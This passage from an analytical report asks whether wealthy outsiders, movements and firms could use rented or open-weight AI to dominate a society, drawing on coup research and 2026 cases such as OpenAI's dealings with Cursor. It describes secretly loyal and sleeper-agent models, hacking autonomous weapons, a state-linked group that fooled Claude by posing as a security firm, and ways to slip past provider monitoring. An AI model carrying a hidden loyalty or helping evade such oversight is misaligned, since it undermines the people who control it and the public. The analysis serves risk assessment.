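# Could wealthy individuals, movements and firms without frontier AI models use AI to gain dominance?

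## Who counts as an outsider, and why outsiders are usually ranked last

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might let a small group of people take control of a country with much less help than such groups needed in the past. Researchers call this an AI-enabled coup when the seizure is abrupt and illegal, and use "extreme power concentration" for the wider outcome, however it comes about. They worry mostly about presidents, generals and executives at the companies that train the most capable AI models. Many people with money, followers or large government contracts hold no such position, but a billionaire can still rent a model and a religious movement can download one. Researchers have paid much less attention to whether that could be enough to dominate a society.

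### Outsiders, insiders and dominance

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An insider is someone whose position in a lab gives them influence over its models, especially a senior executive. An outsider is a person, movement or firm that neither controls the development of a frontier model nor governs a state. An investor with billions in a lab's shares is still an outsider if other people decide what the lab trains and how.

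*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of the models that labs run internally, draws a similar line based on access. Its list of possible coup-makers leaves out ordinary paying customers and includes only the AI system itself, people with privileged access to it, and people with rogue access, which would include a thief who copies the model.

Outsiders can become insiders. Elon Musk was once a donor to OpenAI and now owns a lab, so any judgement about him needs a date. This makes successful outsiders easy to undercount, because someone who wins office or buys a lab stops being an outsider, and later observers will classify the case under heads of state or lab leaders.

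Dominance means power over a state or society that others can no longer contest or reverse by ordinary means, such as an election or a lawsuit. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, sets out three conditions for a similar idea. First, AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, meaning the ability to get the outcomes they favour even when others resist. Second, they use that power to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the disempowerment becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully undo it.

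All three conditions have to hold, and the last, entrenchment, is the hardest for an outsider to meet. A donor who uses AI to swing one election has acquired some power, but has not entrenched it if voters can remove the winner at the next election. Several of the relevant cases took place before capable AI existed, so the useful test for them is only whether the person or group reached a position from which rivals could not dislodge them.

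### Why rulers need people, and what AI labour could change

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers. Any of them can refuse, stall or leave, which gives them some power even if no constitution grants it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research centre in Oxford, starts from this dependence. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson gave the example of a military regime in Ghana that had the guns but could not keep the country functioning without everyone else. Discontent was so widespread that the regime ended up handing power back to a more democratic government.

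Large private projects have the same weakness. Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders have to persuade a workforce of that size that the work is good, or at least tolerable.

AI could remove the need to persuade people if four conditions held together. AI systems would have to match or beat the best human experts at the relevant work, and robots would have to do the physical part. Copies of the AI systems would also have to be cheap to run. Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought roughly estimate that, if a copy needs no more computation than a human brain, an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. Each could work all 8,760 hours of the year, compared with about 1,800 for an American employee. Finally, the copies would have to obey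 orders that a person might refuse, as a soldier may when told to fire on a crowd from his own town. Whether they obeyed would depend on how they were trained.

The leader of such a workforce would have far less reason to bargain with anyone. Stead and Hobbs describe the checks on power that would disappear. Heads of state have always relied on a ruling coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, and company bosses have relied on boards and fellow executives. Ordinary people have been able to withhold their labour, purchases and military service. Davidson told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that a state whose machines do the work no longer needs healthy and empowered citizens to keep up with rival countries.

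This argument concerns systems much more capable than those of April 2025, when the Forethought report appeared, and it depends heavily on the robots. It also doesn't specify who the leader is. Taken at face value, it should favour outsiders, since they have the fewest soldiers and officials to command and so the most to gain from a substitute.

"Cooperation" covers both labour and authority. AI might supply labour to anybody who can pay for it, but authority depends on legal position. The tax office, for example, acts on a minister's instruction because the law makes him the minister. When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that opponents of a would-be autocrat could get their own AI into the state's systems, Davidson doubted it, because the government owns the military robots and chooses their software. A rival's AI could analyse and recommend, but it would have no formal power to act.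 The same applies to an ambitious billionaire, for whom AI civil servants would be of limited use without control of a ministry.

### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three ways in which advanced AI would raise the risk of a coup, even in stable democracies.

An AI system has singular loyalty when it openly obeys one person or small group above laws and institutions. In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, this could happen without any plot. During a crisis with a rival power, an army rushes to buy robots to replace human soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots must obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody makes clear which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots will carry out some illegal orders.

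An AI system is secretly loyal if it covertly serves someone other than its apparent users. A chief executive could replace his engineers with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, until one was designing or running weapons for the army. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, which shows that concealment is possible in principle. Building a loyalty that survives years of outside testing would be much harder. Davidson acknowledged to AXRP that someone might keep a copy of the model and expose it five years later with a better test, and that a real army would run hundreds of different specialised systems, all of which the conspirators would have to compromise or control.

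Exclusive access means that a few people can use AI capabilities nobody else has, in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion or hacking. Forethought expects the number of frontier labs to shrink because the cost of developing frontier models grows about 2.5-fold a year, AI that improves AI could let a leader pull away, and governments might merge competing projects into one. It expects access to narrow inside each lab as well. A company may keep its most dangerous capabilities from the public and most of its staff, while its chief executive demands the unrestricted version. As AI takes over the research, fewer employees will have a reason to use the best model.

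### How the ranking follows

Forethought's conclusion is that the biggest risks come from leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Outsiders are last in this ranking only in the sense that they are missing from it. The authors do not number their premises, but the argument comes apart into four:

- Capability premise: AI will surpass the best human experts at the tasks that seizing power requires.
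- Scarcity premise: few projects will have such AI, and few people inside them will have the full use of it.
- Loyalty premise: those who direct a system's training, or can give orders to those who do, decide whom it serves.
- Deployment premise: loyal systems bring the most power inside armies and governments, and the people who run those institutions decide what goes into them.

Control over AI systems' loyalties could help both lab leaders, who also have access to scarce capabilities, and heads of state and senior officers, who also control deployment. Davidson compared the two positions on the AXRP podcast. The head of a lab has exclusive access by default, but he has no recognised claim on the army's obedience and would have to make AI systems loyal to him in secret. A president can openly demand obedience by citing the chain of command, but he would have to interfere a good deal in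 a lab's work to get exclusive access. Davidson thinks a president might not need it, because openly loyal systems throughout the army could be enough. An outsider starts with no frontier model, no say over how anyone's models are trained and no army.

Historical precedent seems to partly support ranking outsiders last. Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to stage a coup. He gave two reasons. The weapons need soldiers, whom the army trains and who take the rule of law seriously, and there are several manufacturers, who would all have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single lab whose AI designed everyone's weapons would remove the need for collusion. But private firms have brought about coups before, where the state was weak enough. Davidson recalled the "banana republics", poor countries where rich American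 companies arranged coups to suit their business.

### Which premises an outsider might escape

The scarcity premise looks the most vulnerable, and much of the evidence against it is in Forethought's own footnotes. The computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about threefold a year, and less well-funded groups can often reproduce frontier capabilities one to a couple of years late. By one count, four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. Forethought judges these trends weaker than the ones pushing towards concentration. It also argues that even a one-year delay could be too long. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in four months, leaving a follower one year behind with no hope of catching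 up.

If the delay stays short, the outsider has roughly what everyone else has, including the people who want to stop him, so access alone gives him no advantage over them. Davidson and his colleagues rely on this when they recommend that labs share strategic and general intellectual capabilities widely, so that many actors can keep one another in check.

The loyalty premise is also incomplete. Anyone who has a copy of a model can retrain it, without a lab's permission, to serve as an obedient staff. Planting a secret loyalty in systems that an army or ministry will use is much harder, and would take an accomplice inside a lab or supplier, or a very skilled hacker.

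An outsider might overcome the deployment barrier through followers who already hold office, politicians who owe him their seats, or officials who depend on his software. Force is less promising. Forethought describes one military path that requires no prior deployment by the state, which is to build a private robot army quickly and in secret, but this takes factories and weapons research of a quality that only a frontier lab is likely to have. Forethought also notes that a very small group can carry out a successful coup. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. But other soldiers tend to side with whoever they expect to win, and they would presumably not expect that of ten armed employees of a software company.

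Money offers a route to dominance that has little to do with the four premises. Hadshar expects automation to move income from workers to owners of capital, and the richest to gain political influence more easily as wealth concentrates. Outsiders can benefit from both trends because they can own capital without owning a lab. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists ways a company at the technological frontier might make a temporary lead permanent: buying up rare minerals and sites for power generation, filing patents on a huge scale, and shaping regulation. An outsider with enough money could attempt most of these, but would lack the early knowledge of what is about to become valuable.

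The best argument for taking outsiders seriously is that an actor can gain an advantage by combining AI with something its rivals lack, which Stead and Hobbs call asymmetric advantage from AI. One of their examples is a government that adds AI to its existing security apparatus. A billionaire's fortune, a movement's disciplined membership, or a satellite network that an army cannot replace might give an outsider the same kind of advantage, even if everyone had the same model.

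### Three ways to get AI, and ten cases

Outsiders can buy access to a model that runs on its developer's or a cloud company's computers. This gives them the best publicly available capability, but the provider sets rules, monitors use, and may restrict or withdraw the service. They can instead download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may copy and run. No developer can then cut them off, but the model may be less capable than frontier models, and they still need hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83% of the market for AI chips by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Outsiders can also become patrons, who give a lab or its leaders money, computing power or political protection and expect influence in return.

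Ten cases test these routes and the premises behind the ranking. OpenAI's dealings with Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, help assess what purchased access is worth when the seller can end it. The case of a billionaire running open-weight models tests how much he could do with no provider to stop him. The record of OpenAI's donors, board members and investors is evidence on whether patrons get the control they think they are paying for. Technology money in the 2026 US midterm elections shows what a fortune can buy in a large democracy with rich people on several sides. Bidzina Ivanishvili came to dominate the small country of Georgia, so his career tests whether an outsider needs AI at all. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and devoted members, and its case tests whether AI could have replaced its cadres, the trained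 and committed people through whom a movement acts. The Gülen movement, a Turkish religious network, tests the deployment premise because its followers held posts inside the state. Palantir, which sells data software to governments, is a broker that joins a state's data, AI models and officials into one working system, and its case tests whether that position brings power over the customer. Starlink and Starshield, the satellite services of Musk's company SpaceX, test what an owner can do when an army at war depends on his equipment. The East India Company and the Russian mercenary group Wagner had soldiers of their own, which most outsiders lack, and their histories show how far a private army can go before a state regains control of it.

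## Purchased access that can be withdrawn: OpenAI and Cursor

An outsider who rents a model depends on the seller continuing to supply it, which is one reason to rank outsiders below lab leaders. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would cut off a large customer, the coding tool Cursor, but it reversed the decision three months later.

### The notice and the reversal

Cursor is a program for writing code with AI that lets developers choose among models from several companies. Its maker, Anysphere, relied heavily on the labs' models. In April 2026 Anysphere announced a partnership with Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had merged with his AI lab xAI two months earlier. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*, SpaceX could then either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion break-up fee. In June it chose to buy. Fortune (2026) described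 the aim as a coding agent that could compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The purchase closed on 14 August.

Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to wind down its contract to supply Cursor, and proposed a shutoff on 12 November. In its public notice, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI objected to the new owner and did not accuse Cursor of anything. It wrote that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX. The violation was distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model.

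OpenAI also had only a limited time to cancel its agreement with Cursor after a change of ownership, so it could not wait to see how SpaceX behaved. It was about to release a more capable model, Astra, and said it had "a new level of accountability" for how that model was used. OpenAI gave Cursor the longest notice that the contract provided for, but decided not to supply it with future models.

Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure" (International Business Times Australia, *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*). He said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic and that the two companies were talking. Musk wrote that he couldn't care less. Truell had a commercial motive for playing down the damage, but Cursor did have other suppliers. Anthropic's Claude models already handled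 a large share of its usage, and Anthropic promised more computing capacity for them. SpaceX had said in June that it was training a model jointly with Cursor, and the two released Grok 4.5 in July. The Next Web (2026) reports that it was available on every Cursor plan.

OpenAI did not cut off Cursor's access. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new cutoff date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Under the agreement, Cursor, which SpaceX had by then renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and also get Astra, a model OpenAI had said in August it would withhold. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

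OpenAI did not explain the reversal. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats unconfirmed guesses by TechCrunch, a technology news site, that OpenAI wanted revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX wanted to keep a popular supplier in a product it had just bought for $60 billion. The threat may have won OpenAI better terms, but it is hard to say how much SpaceX gave up because the protections are unpublished.

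The case is limited evidence about outsiders, because by the time of the notice Cursor belonged to a company with its own frontier lab, and nobody had accused it of seeking political power. It is better evidence of how a seller treats a rich customer it distrusts.

### How a provider controls a customer

When a business uses a model through an API (a programming interface), its software sends each request to the provider with a key that identifies the account. The provider runs the model and returns the answer, which gives it several ways to control what the customer does.

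Customers who buy access to a model agree to a contract. The standard terms forbid uses such as hacking, fraud and training a competing model on the answers. Large buyers negotiate their own terms, and OpenAI wrote that it typically relies on a custom contract with a partner of SpaceX's size. Identity checks connect the account to a real person or company. Since 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to provide a government-issued identity document before they can use some of its more advanced models.

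Once the customer is using the service, automated filters look for forbidden requests, and staff can examine any that the filters flag. OpenAI normally keeps API traffic for up to 30 days to investigate abuse, but it lets some approved customers opt out. A wealthy and respectable buyer may therefore get more privacy than a small one.

Rate limits cap how much a customer can use in a minute or a day. Replacing a workforce with thousands of copies of a model working around the clock would require limits far above those of an ordinary account, and someone at the provider would probably ask what the copies were for. The provider also decides which models each account can use. Under OpenAI's August plan, Cursor would have kept access to the existing models until November but would not have received Astra. The provider can also close the account or end the contract.

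These controls apply to accounts, and one buyer can have many. Even if OpenAI had ended its contract with Cursor, developers could have used their own OpenAI keys in the program or reached the models through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. OpenAI wanted to keep those developers and said it would help them through the transition. But a buyer it wanted to exclude could try the same routes, perhaps through subsidiaries or friendly contractors. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to identify all of that buyer's accounts and get the cloud companies to cooperate.

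### Would the provider notice?

Revoking access can stop a buyer from using purchased AI to seize power only if the provider notices what the buyer is doing, wants to act, and acts in time, and the buyer has no good substitute.

OpenAI could easily notice a $60 billion acquisition, but distillation at xAI was harder to detect. In its notice, OpenAI relies on Musk's testimony as evidence of the distillation and mentions no findings from its own monitoring. If the best public evidence that a rival lab copied a model's answers is the lab owner's later admission in court, less conspicuous misuse could continue for a long time.

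Providers catch some of the customers who misuse their models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to break into computer systems. The group targeted about thirty organisations and got into a few. Its members split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic's monitoring caught the group, but only after some of the intrusions had succeeded. After detecting the activity in mid-September, Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent and banned accounts as it identified them.

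Hacking leaves technical traces, but someone trying to dominate a country would use AI mostly for planning, drafting, legal research, recruitment and analysing rivals, and those requests would look like those of any law firm or consultancy. That person could also divide the work among several providers, so that none of them would see enough to guess its purpose.

### Would the provider want to act?

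OpenAI said it made the cutoff because it distrusted SpaceX, but it also had a commercial interest, since it sells a coding agent, Codex, that competes with Cursor. Analysts at the research firm IDC argued in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal turned access to models into a competitive tool. OpenAI may have had both motives, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

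Anthropic had done something similar a year earlier, in June 2025. After reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, a competitor of Cursor, Anthropic cut most of the Claude capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Windsurf regained its access to Claude when another company bought it. In both cases, the provider acted against a customer because a rival lab was taking it over. A billionaire who owns supermarkets and newspapers would not alarm a provider in the same way, even if he were much more dangerous to his country.

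A provider's commercial interests can also protect the buyer from a cutoff. The largest customers bring in the most revenue and have the best lawyers, and some sell the provider things it needs. SpaceX owns Cursor, whose users rely heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. Clubic, again citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity. If Anthropic suspected SpaceX of serious misuse, cutting off access could put Anthropic's own computing supply at risk, so it would have good reason to negotiate first, or to hope that its suspicion was wrong.

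A provider might side with the buyer for other reasons too. Its leaders could share his politics, or expect him to win and want his favour afterwards. He might have invested in the company. A government that supports him could also press the provider to continue. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (see the case of Palantir) shows that states have their own views about whom a lab should serve. If a lab's leader joins the plot, the power to revoke access will no longer restrain the plotters, and the leader could use it against their opponents.

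Most of what a rich person does to gain influence is legal, including lobbying, funding candidates, buying media companies and suing critics. A provider can still withdraw service over lawful activity. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended the account of Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a congressman then running for US president. A political committee set up by Silicon Valley entrepreneurs to support Phillips had commissioned the bot. OpenAI said that its rules did not allow political campaigning or impersonating a person without consent. The committee had wanted Delphi to switch to open-source technology, but Delphi took the bot down.

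OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 still prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. A month earlier, Anthropic had narrowed its general ban on such work to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. Anthropic's policy therefore allows an honest lobbyist to use Claude to draft an amendment.

Enforcement will probably depend on how visible the activity is. Reporters notice a talking imitation of a candidate, but not a hundred lobbyists who each use a model to prepare for meetings. The provider would also have trouble distinguishing those lobbyists from civil servants or students of public policy. A campaign for dominance may be dangerous because of the combined effect of many lawful steps, while providers mostly judge single requests and accounts. It is also doubtful whether they should do more, because a company that withdrew AI from lawful political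 work for fear of where it was leading would itself be exercising considerable political power.

### Would a cutoff come in time, and would it hurt?

OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, whereas Windsurf had less than five, according to its chief executive. Contracts largely explain the difference, and a buyer who expects trouble can negotiate a long notice period while still looking like a good customer. Public rules offer less protection. The Next Web notes that Europe has written rules for this kind of dependency, but the relevant EU law, the Data Act, makes it easier for customers to switch cloud services and does not oblige a supplier to keep selling.

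Even a cutoff that took 76 days would be fast enough to interfere with an attempt at dominance that takes years, such as a slow takeover of a country's media and parties. It would be far too slow in a coup, which may be over in a day. A provider could presumably close an account at once, whatever the contract said, but it would first need evidence of a crime. It also cannot take back what the model has already produced. Software would keep running after the cutoff, and people could continue with a plan they had already begun to carry out.

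A cutoff would do the most damage to someone who had replaced his staff with purchased AI. He would no longer need people who might refuse his orders, but the provider would gain much of their power to refuse. A cutoff would stop every rented copy of a model at once, whereas human employees desert one at a time, and some stay out of loyalty or because they need the wages. A cautious plotter would keep enough people, or enough computers of his own, to survive a cutoff, but he would then save much less by using AI.

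Whether a buyer who loses access can buy elsewhere depends on the market. OpenAI served 5% of Cursor's traffic, so Cursor could have moved its users to Claude or Grok with little trouble. The Next Web judged that the cutoff would have hurt Cursor more in June, before its new owner's lab could offer a replacement. A buyer without an affiliated lab could still turn to another provider or, if his needs were modest enough, to an open-weight model.

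Revocation is a weak check on a buyer who can easily switch provider, but it is somewhat reassuring that the buyer's opponents can usually buy the same models. If only one or two companies sold the best AI, losing access would be a severe blow, but everyone else's safety would depend on the judgement of one or two chief executives.

### Capabilities that a lab does not sell

Sometimes a lab refuses to sell access in the first place. In 2026 Anthropic developed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too dangerous to release to the public because of its hacking abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks, and could discover and exploit weaknesses in software without human help. Anthropic limited access to its own staff and a small set of outside customers. It later added the partners in Project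 Glasswing, a programme that gives selected companies the model so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable. The partners include Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google and the bank JPMorgan Chase.

Someone without an army could use such a model to help seize power. Forethought describes a coup in which someone hacks autonomous weapons during a constitutional crisis, disabling some and seizing others. This would require armies to have widely deployed fully autonomous weapons. A less ambitious plan would target ordinary computer networks. A few people might knock out communications or payments at a critical moment, with far fewer skilled hackers than they would have needed before. However, the model best suited to this is not on public sale, so an outsider could not simply rent it.

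Anthropic admitted some outsiders to Project Glasswing, but money alone did not get anyone in. It included JPMorgan Chase, for example, because a great deal depends on the bank's computers. An owner of other important infrastructure, such as a telephone or satellite network, could make the same case. The partners receive the model for defence, but finding a flaw takes much the same work whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. Anthropic therefore has to trust its partners' intentions or watch closely what they do.

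Critics object that the arrangement lets one private company decide which infrastructure deserves protection and who may defend themselves. An attack could harm a hospital system or a small country's electricity grid as badly as a large American bank, and no public body has agreed on criteria for giving them access. A state that cannot protect its own networks without a favour from a foreign company has lost some of its sovereignty. The objection is also relevant to coups, because if a lab decides who gets the strongest tools for attack and defence, governments, corporations and political factions all have a reason to pressure it or place their own people inside it.

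The best defence of Glasswing is that open release would have been worse. Attackers need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to repair thousands, so giving Mythos to everyone on the same day would probably have helped attackers first. That justifies giving defenders a head start, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should choose which defenders get it. A government or an independent body could choose them instead, though that would carry its own risk of favouritism.

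How much this matters depends on how long Anthropic's lead lasts. Anthropic has said that securing the world's computer systems might take years, while AI is likely to advance substantially within months. Competing labs will probably build models that are just as good at hacking, and some labs may be less careful about who their customers are. Open-weight models are likely to have such abilities later.

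## What a billionaire could run on open-weight models

A billionaire who downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to fear a notice like the one OpenAI sent SpaceX about Cursor. But he gives up capability to the extent that open models trail closed ones.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many AI tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released that April, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in the same week as Kimi, scored 158.2.

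The lag seems to be longer in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. In one attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and it warns against applying its findings to anything other than hacking.

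AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models were catching up by its tests. But in October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index. The two organisations use different tests, so the higher figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

Moonshot released the weights of a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026. On Moonshot's own scores, reproduced in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, it looks almost level with the frontier on some work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well an AI carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer, it scored 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's Astra. On ExploitBench, a hacking test, Kimi scored 74.7 and Astra 100. Part of that gap is deliberate,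 because Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of the training to limit misuse, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

A developer's own scores deserve some suspicion, and developers can train models on the kinds of questions used in public tests. Agent Arena, which ranks models by how real users' tasks turn out, put Kimi first among open-weight models but only thirteenth overall. A billionaire choosing a model in late 2026 could therefore expect it to be close to the frontier for much office and programming work, and about half a year behind for hacking.

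A billionaire using open-weight models would be further behind the labs' own staff than these figures suggest, because Epoch and AISI measure the lag from a closed model's public release, and staff can use the model before then.

### What a billion dollars a year would buy

Mistral, a French company, released the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 29 October 2026. It also runs the model for customers, and its prices give a rough idea of what running the model costs. It charges $0.70 per million tokens of input and $2.10 per million tokens of output (Mistral, 2026). A token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word.

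Suppose an agent, a copy of the model that works through a task by itself, writes 50 tokens a second. It would write 180,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of about $0.38. Running it nonstop for a year (8,760 hours) would cost about $3,300, so $1 billion would pay for roughly 300,000 agents for a year.

Agents usually read far more than they write, because they have to read documents, program files and the results of their earlier steps. If each agent reads 20 tokens for every token it writes, the cost per agent rises to $2.90 an hour and the number of agents falls to about 39,000. The same budget would run far fewer agents on Kimi K3.1 Pro, at Moonshot's prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written.

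| Model | Agents that only write | Agents that read 20 tokens per token written |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | about 300,000 | about 39,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 63,000 | about 13,000 |

The right-hand column is probably too pessimistic. An agent on a long task rereads much of the same material at every step, and Mistral charges a tenth of its normal price for text that its system has kept from a recent request. If nine-tenths of the text the agents read were charged at that lower rate, $1 billion would pay for about 133,000 Mistral agents.

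These estimates use Mistral's list prices for its hosted service as a proxy for the cost of running the weights privately. Mistral could revoke a customer's access to that service, as any host could. Its price may include a substantial profit or may be set below cost to attract customers, so the true cost of running the weights privately could be well above or below these estimates.

For comparison, Anthropic reported roughly 30,000 agents on its most-used internal platform in September 2026. A billionaire who spent $1 billion a year could apparently run as many agents as one of the leading labs.

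### Why agents are not equal workers

The billionaire's AI workforce could not do all the same things as Anthropic's. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, tested models on jobs from fields such as finance, law and cybersecurity in November 2026. CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first but completed only 12% of the tasks. The open-weight DeepSeek 4.1 Flash completed 5.4% and GLM 5.3 completed 2.7%. Running more copies of GLM would not necessarily help with the tasks it cannot do.

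Small differences in reliability also matter more as a job gets longer. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* gives the example of a job that takes twenty correct steps in a row. An agent that makes a mistake in 15% of steps finishes the job less than 4% of the time, while one that makes a mistake in 5% of steps finishes it 36% of the time, about nine times as often.

A rich owner can partly make up for this by trying repeatedly. AISI found that, on hacking tasks both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so DeepSeek's owner could make more than forty attempts for the same money. Repetition works well when success is easy to recognise, for example when a program either runs or crashes. It works badly for judging whether a general is about to change sides, because nobody can check forty answers against the truth in time. Copies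 of one model are also likely to share its blind spots, so agreement among thousands of them is weaker evidence than agreement among thousands of people.

Agents can run without a break, so 39,000 of them work as many hours as about 190,000 American employees. The extra hours would be most valuable for work that is plentiful and easy to check, such as searching company records, translating, writing software or drafting letters to every local official in a country.

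### What downloading frees the owner from

A billionaire who runs an open-weight model on his own machines avoids the account closures, filters and staff reviews that a lab's customers face. AISI notes that the developer also cannot change or retire a model that someone else is running. The billionaire can therefore use the same model throughout a five-year plan, while customers of a hosted service have to accept its updates.

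He can also retrain the model, and its built-in refusals protect less once the weights are public.

Licences impose few limits on a billionaire. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral lets users retrain the model and use it commercially, but requires a separate licence from anyone who offers it to others as a service. Moonshot requires an agreement from companies that sell access to Kimi K3.1 Pro and take in more than $20 million a year. Neither condition affects a billionaire who runs the models for his own purposes. If he did break a licence, the developer would have to find out and sue him, which is much slower than disabling an API key.

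### What the owner still needs

The most obvious need is chips. IT之家 reports that the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, which is far too much for a home computer's graphics card. Mistral's instructions show its smaller model running on eight data-centre processors.

One such server can run many agents at once. If each server could write 5,000 tokens a second in total (a figure assumed only to show the scale), a workforce about the size of the example's, with 300,000 agents, would need 3,000 servers with 24,000 processors. At 1.5 kilowatts per processor, including cooling, they would draw 36 megawatts. A billionaire could pay for this, but he would have to deal with a chip supplier, builders, an electricity company and probably permit officials. They would all know that he was building something large, though not what he meant to do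 with it.

Nvidia's dominance of the chip market gives the company and the US government, which regulates its exports, a good deal of influence over such a project. Chinese chips may weaken that influence. CafeF reports that the Chinese company Huawei had Kimi K3.1 Pro running on its own Ascend chips the day the weights came out. A buyer cut off by the United States might turn to China, but would then depend on the Chinese government's goodwill.

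Renting servers is faster than building a data centre, but a cloud company can end the contract or turn off the machines, much as a lab can revoke access to its model. Three American firms control most of the world's AI computing capacity. A host that only rents out servers can see less of what a customer does than a lab that runs the model for him. It would know his identity and his bill, but it would not normally read what his agents write. He could also spread the work among smaller hosts in several countries, though this would take some extra money and effort.

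The owner also needs skilled staff to keep thousands of servers working, adapt the model, connect it to his companies' records and check its output. They would be a tiny group compared with the workforce that the agents replaced, but they would understand the system better than anyone else, and a few of them could leak its instructions or shut it down. A billionaire who used agents to avoid depending on people who might refuse him would still depend on this smaller group, and each member would be more important.

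A billionaire planning to take over a country would also have to trust the foreign company that trained his model. He could not inspect the model's trillions of parameters for a secret loyalty to the developer or its government. Further training might remove such a loyalty, but he would have no reliable way to tell whether it had.

Finally, he depends on others to release the next model. In August 2026 Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first time it had done so for its top series. Three months later it offered the successor, Qwen4-Max, only by subscription and announced no plans to release its weights. The billionaire could keep using the models he had already downloaded, but they would fall further behind each month if companies stopped giving away strong models.

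Training a replacement himself would cost the billionaire much more than the $1 billion a year in the example. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. He wants universities, governments and philanthropists to build a shared open research effort, but concedes that even a well-funded one could not match the budgets of the largest labs. A billionaire who did match them would no longer be one of the outsiders this report covers.

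### When a lag of months becomes a large gap

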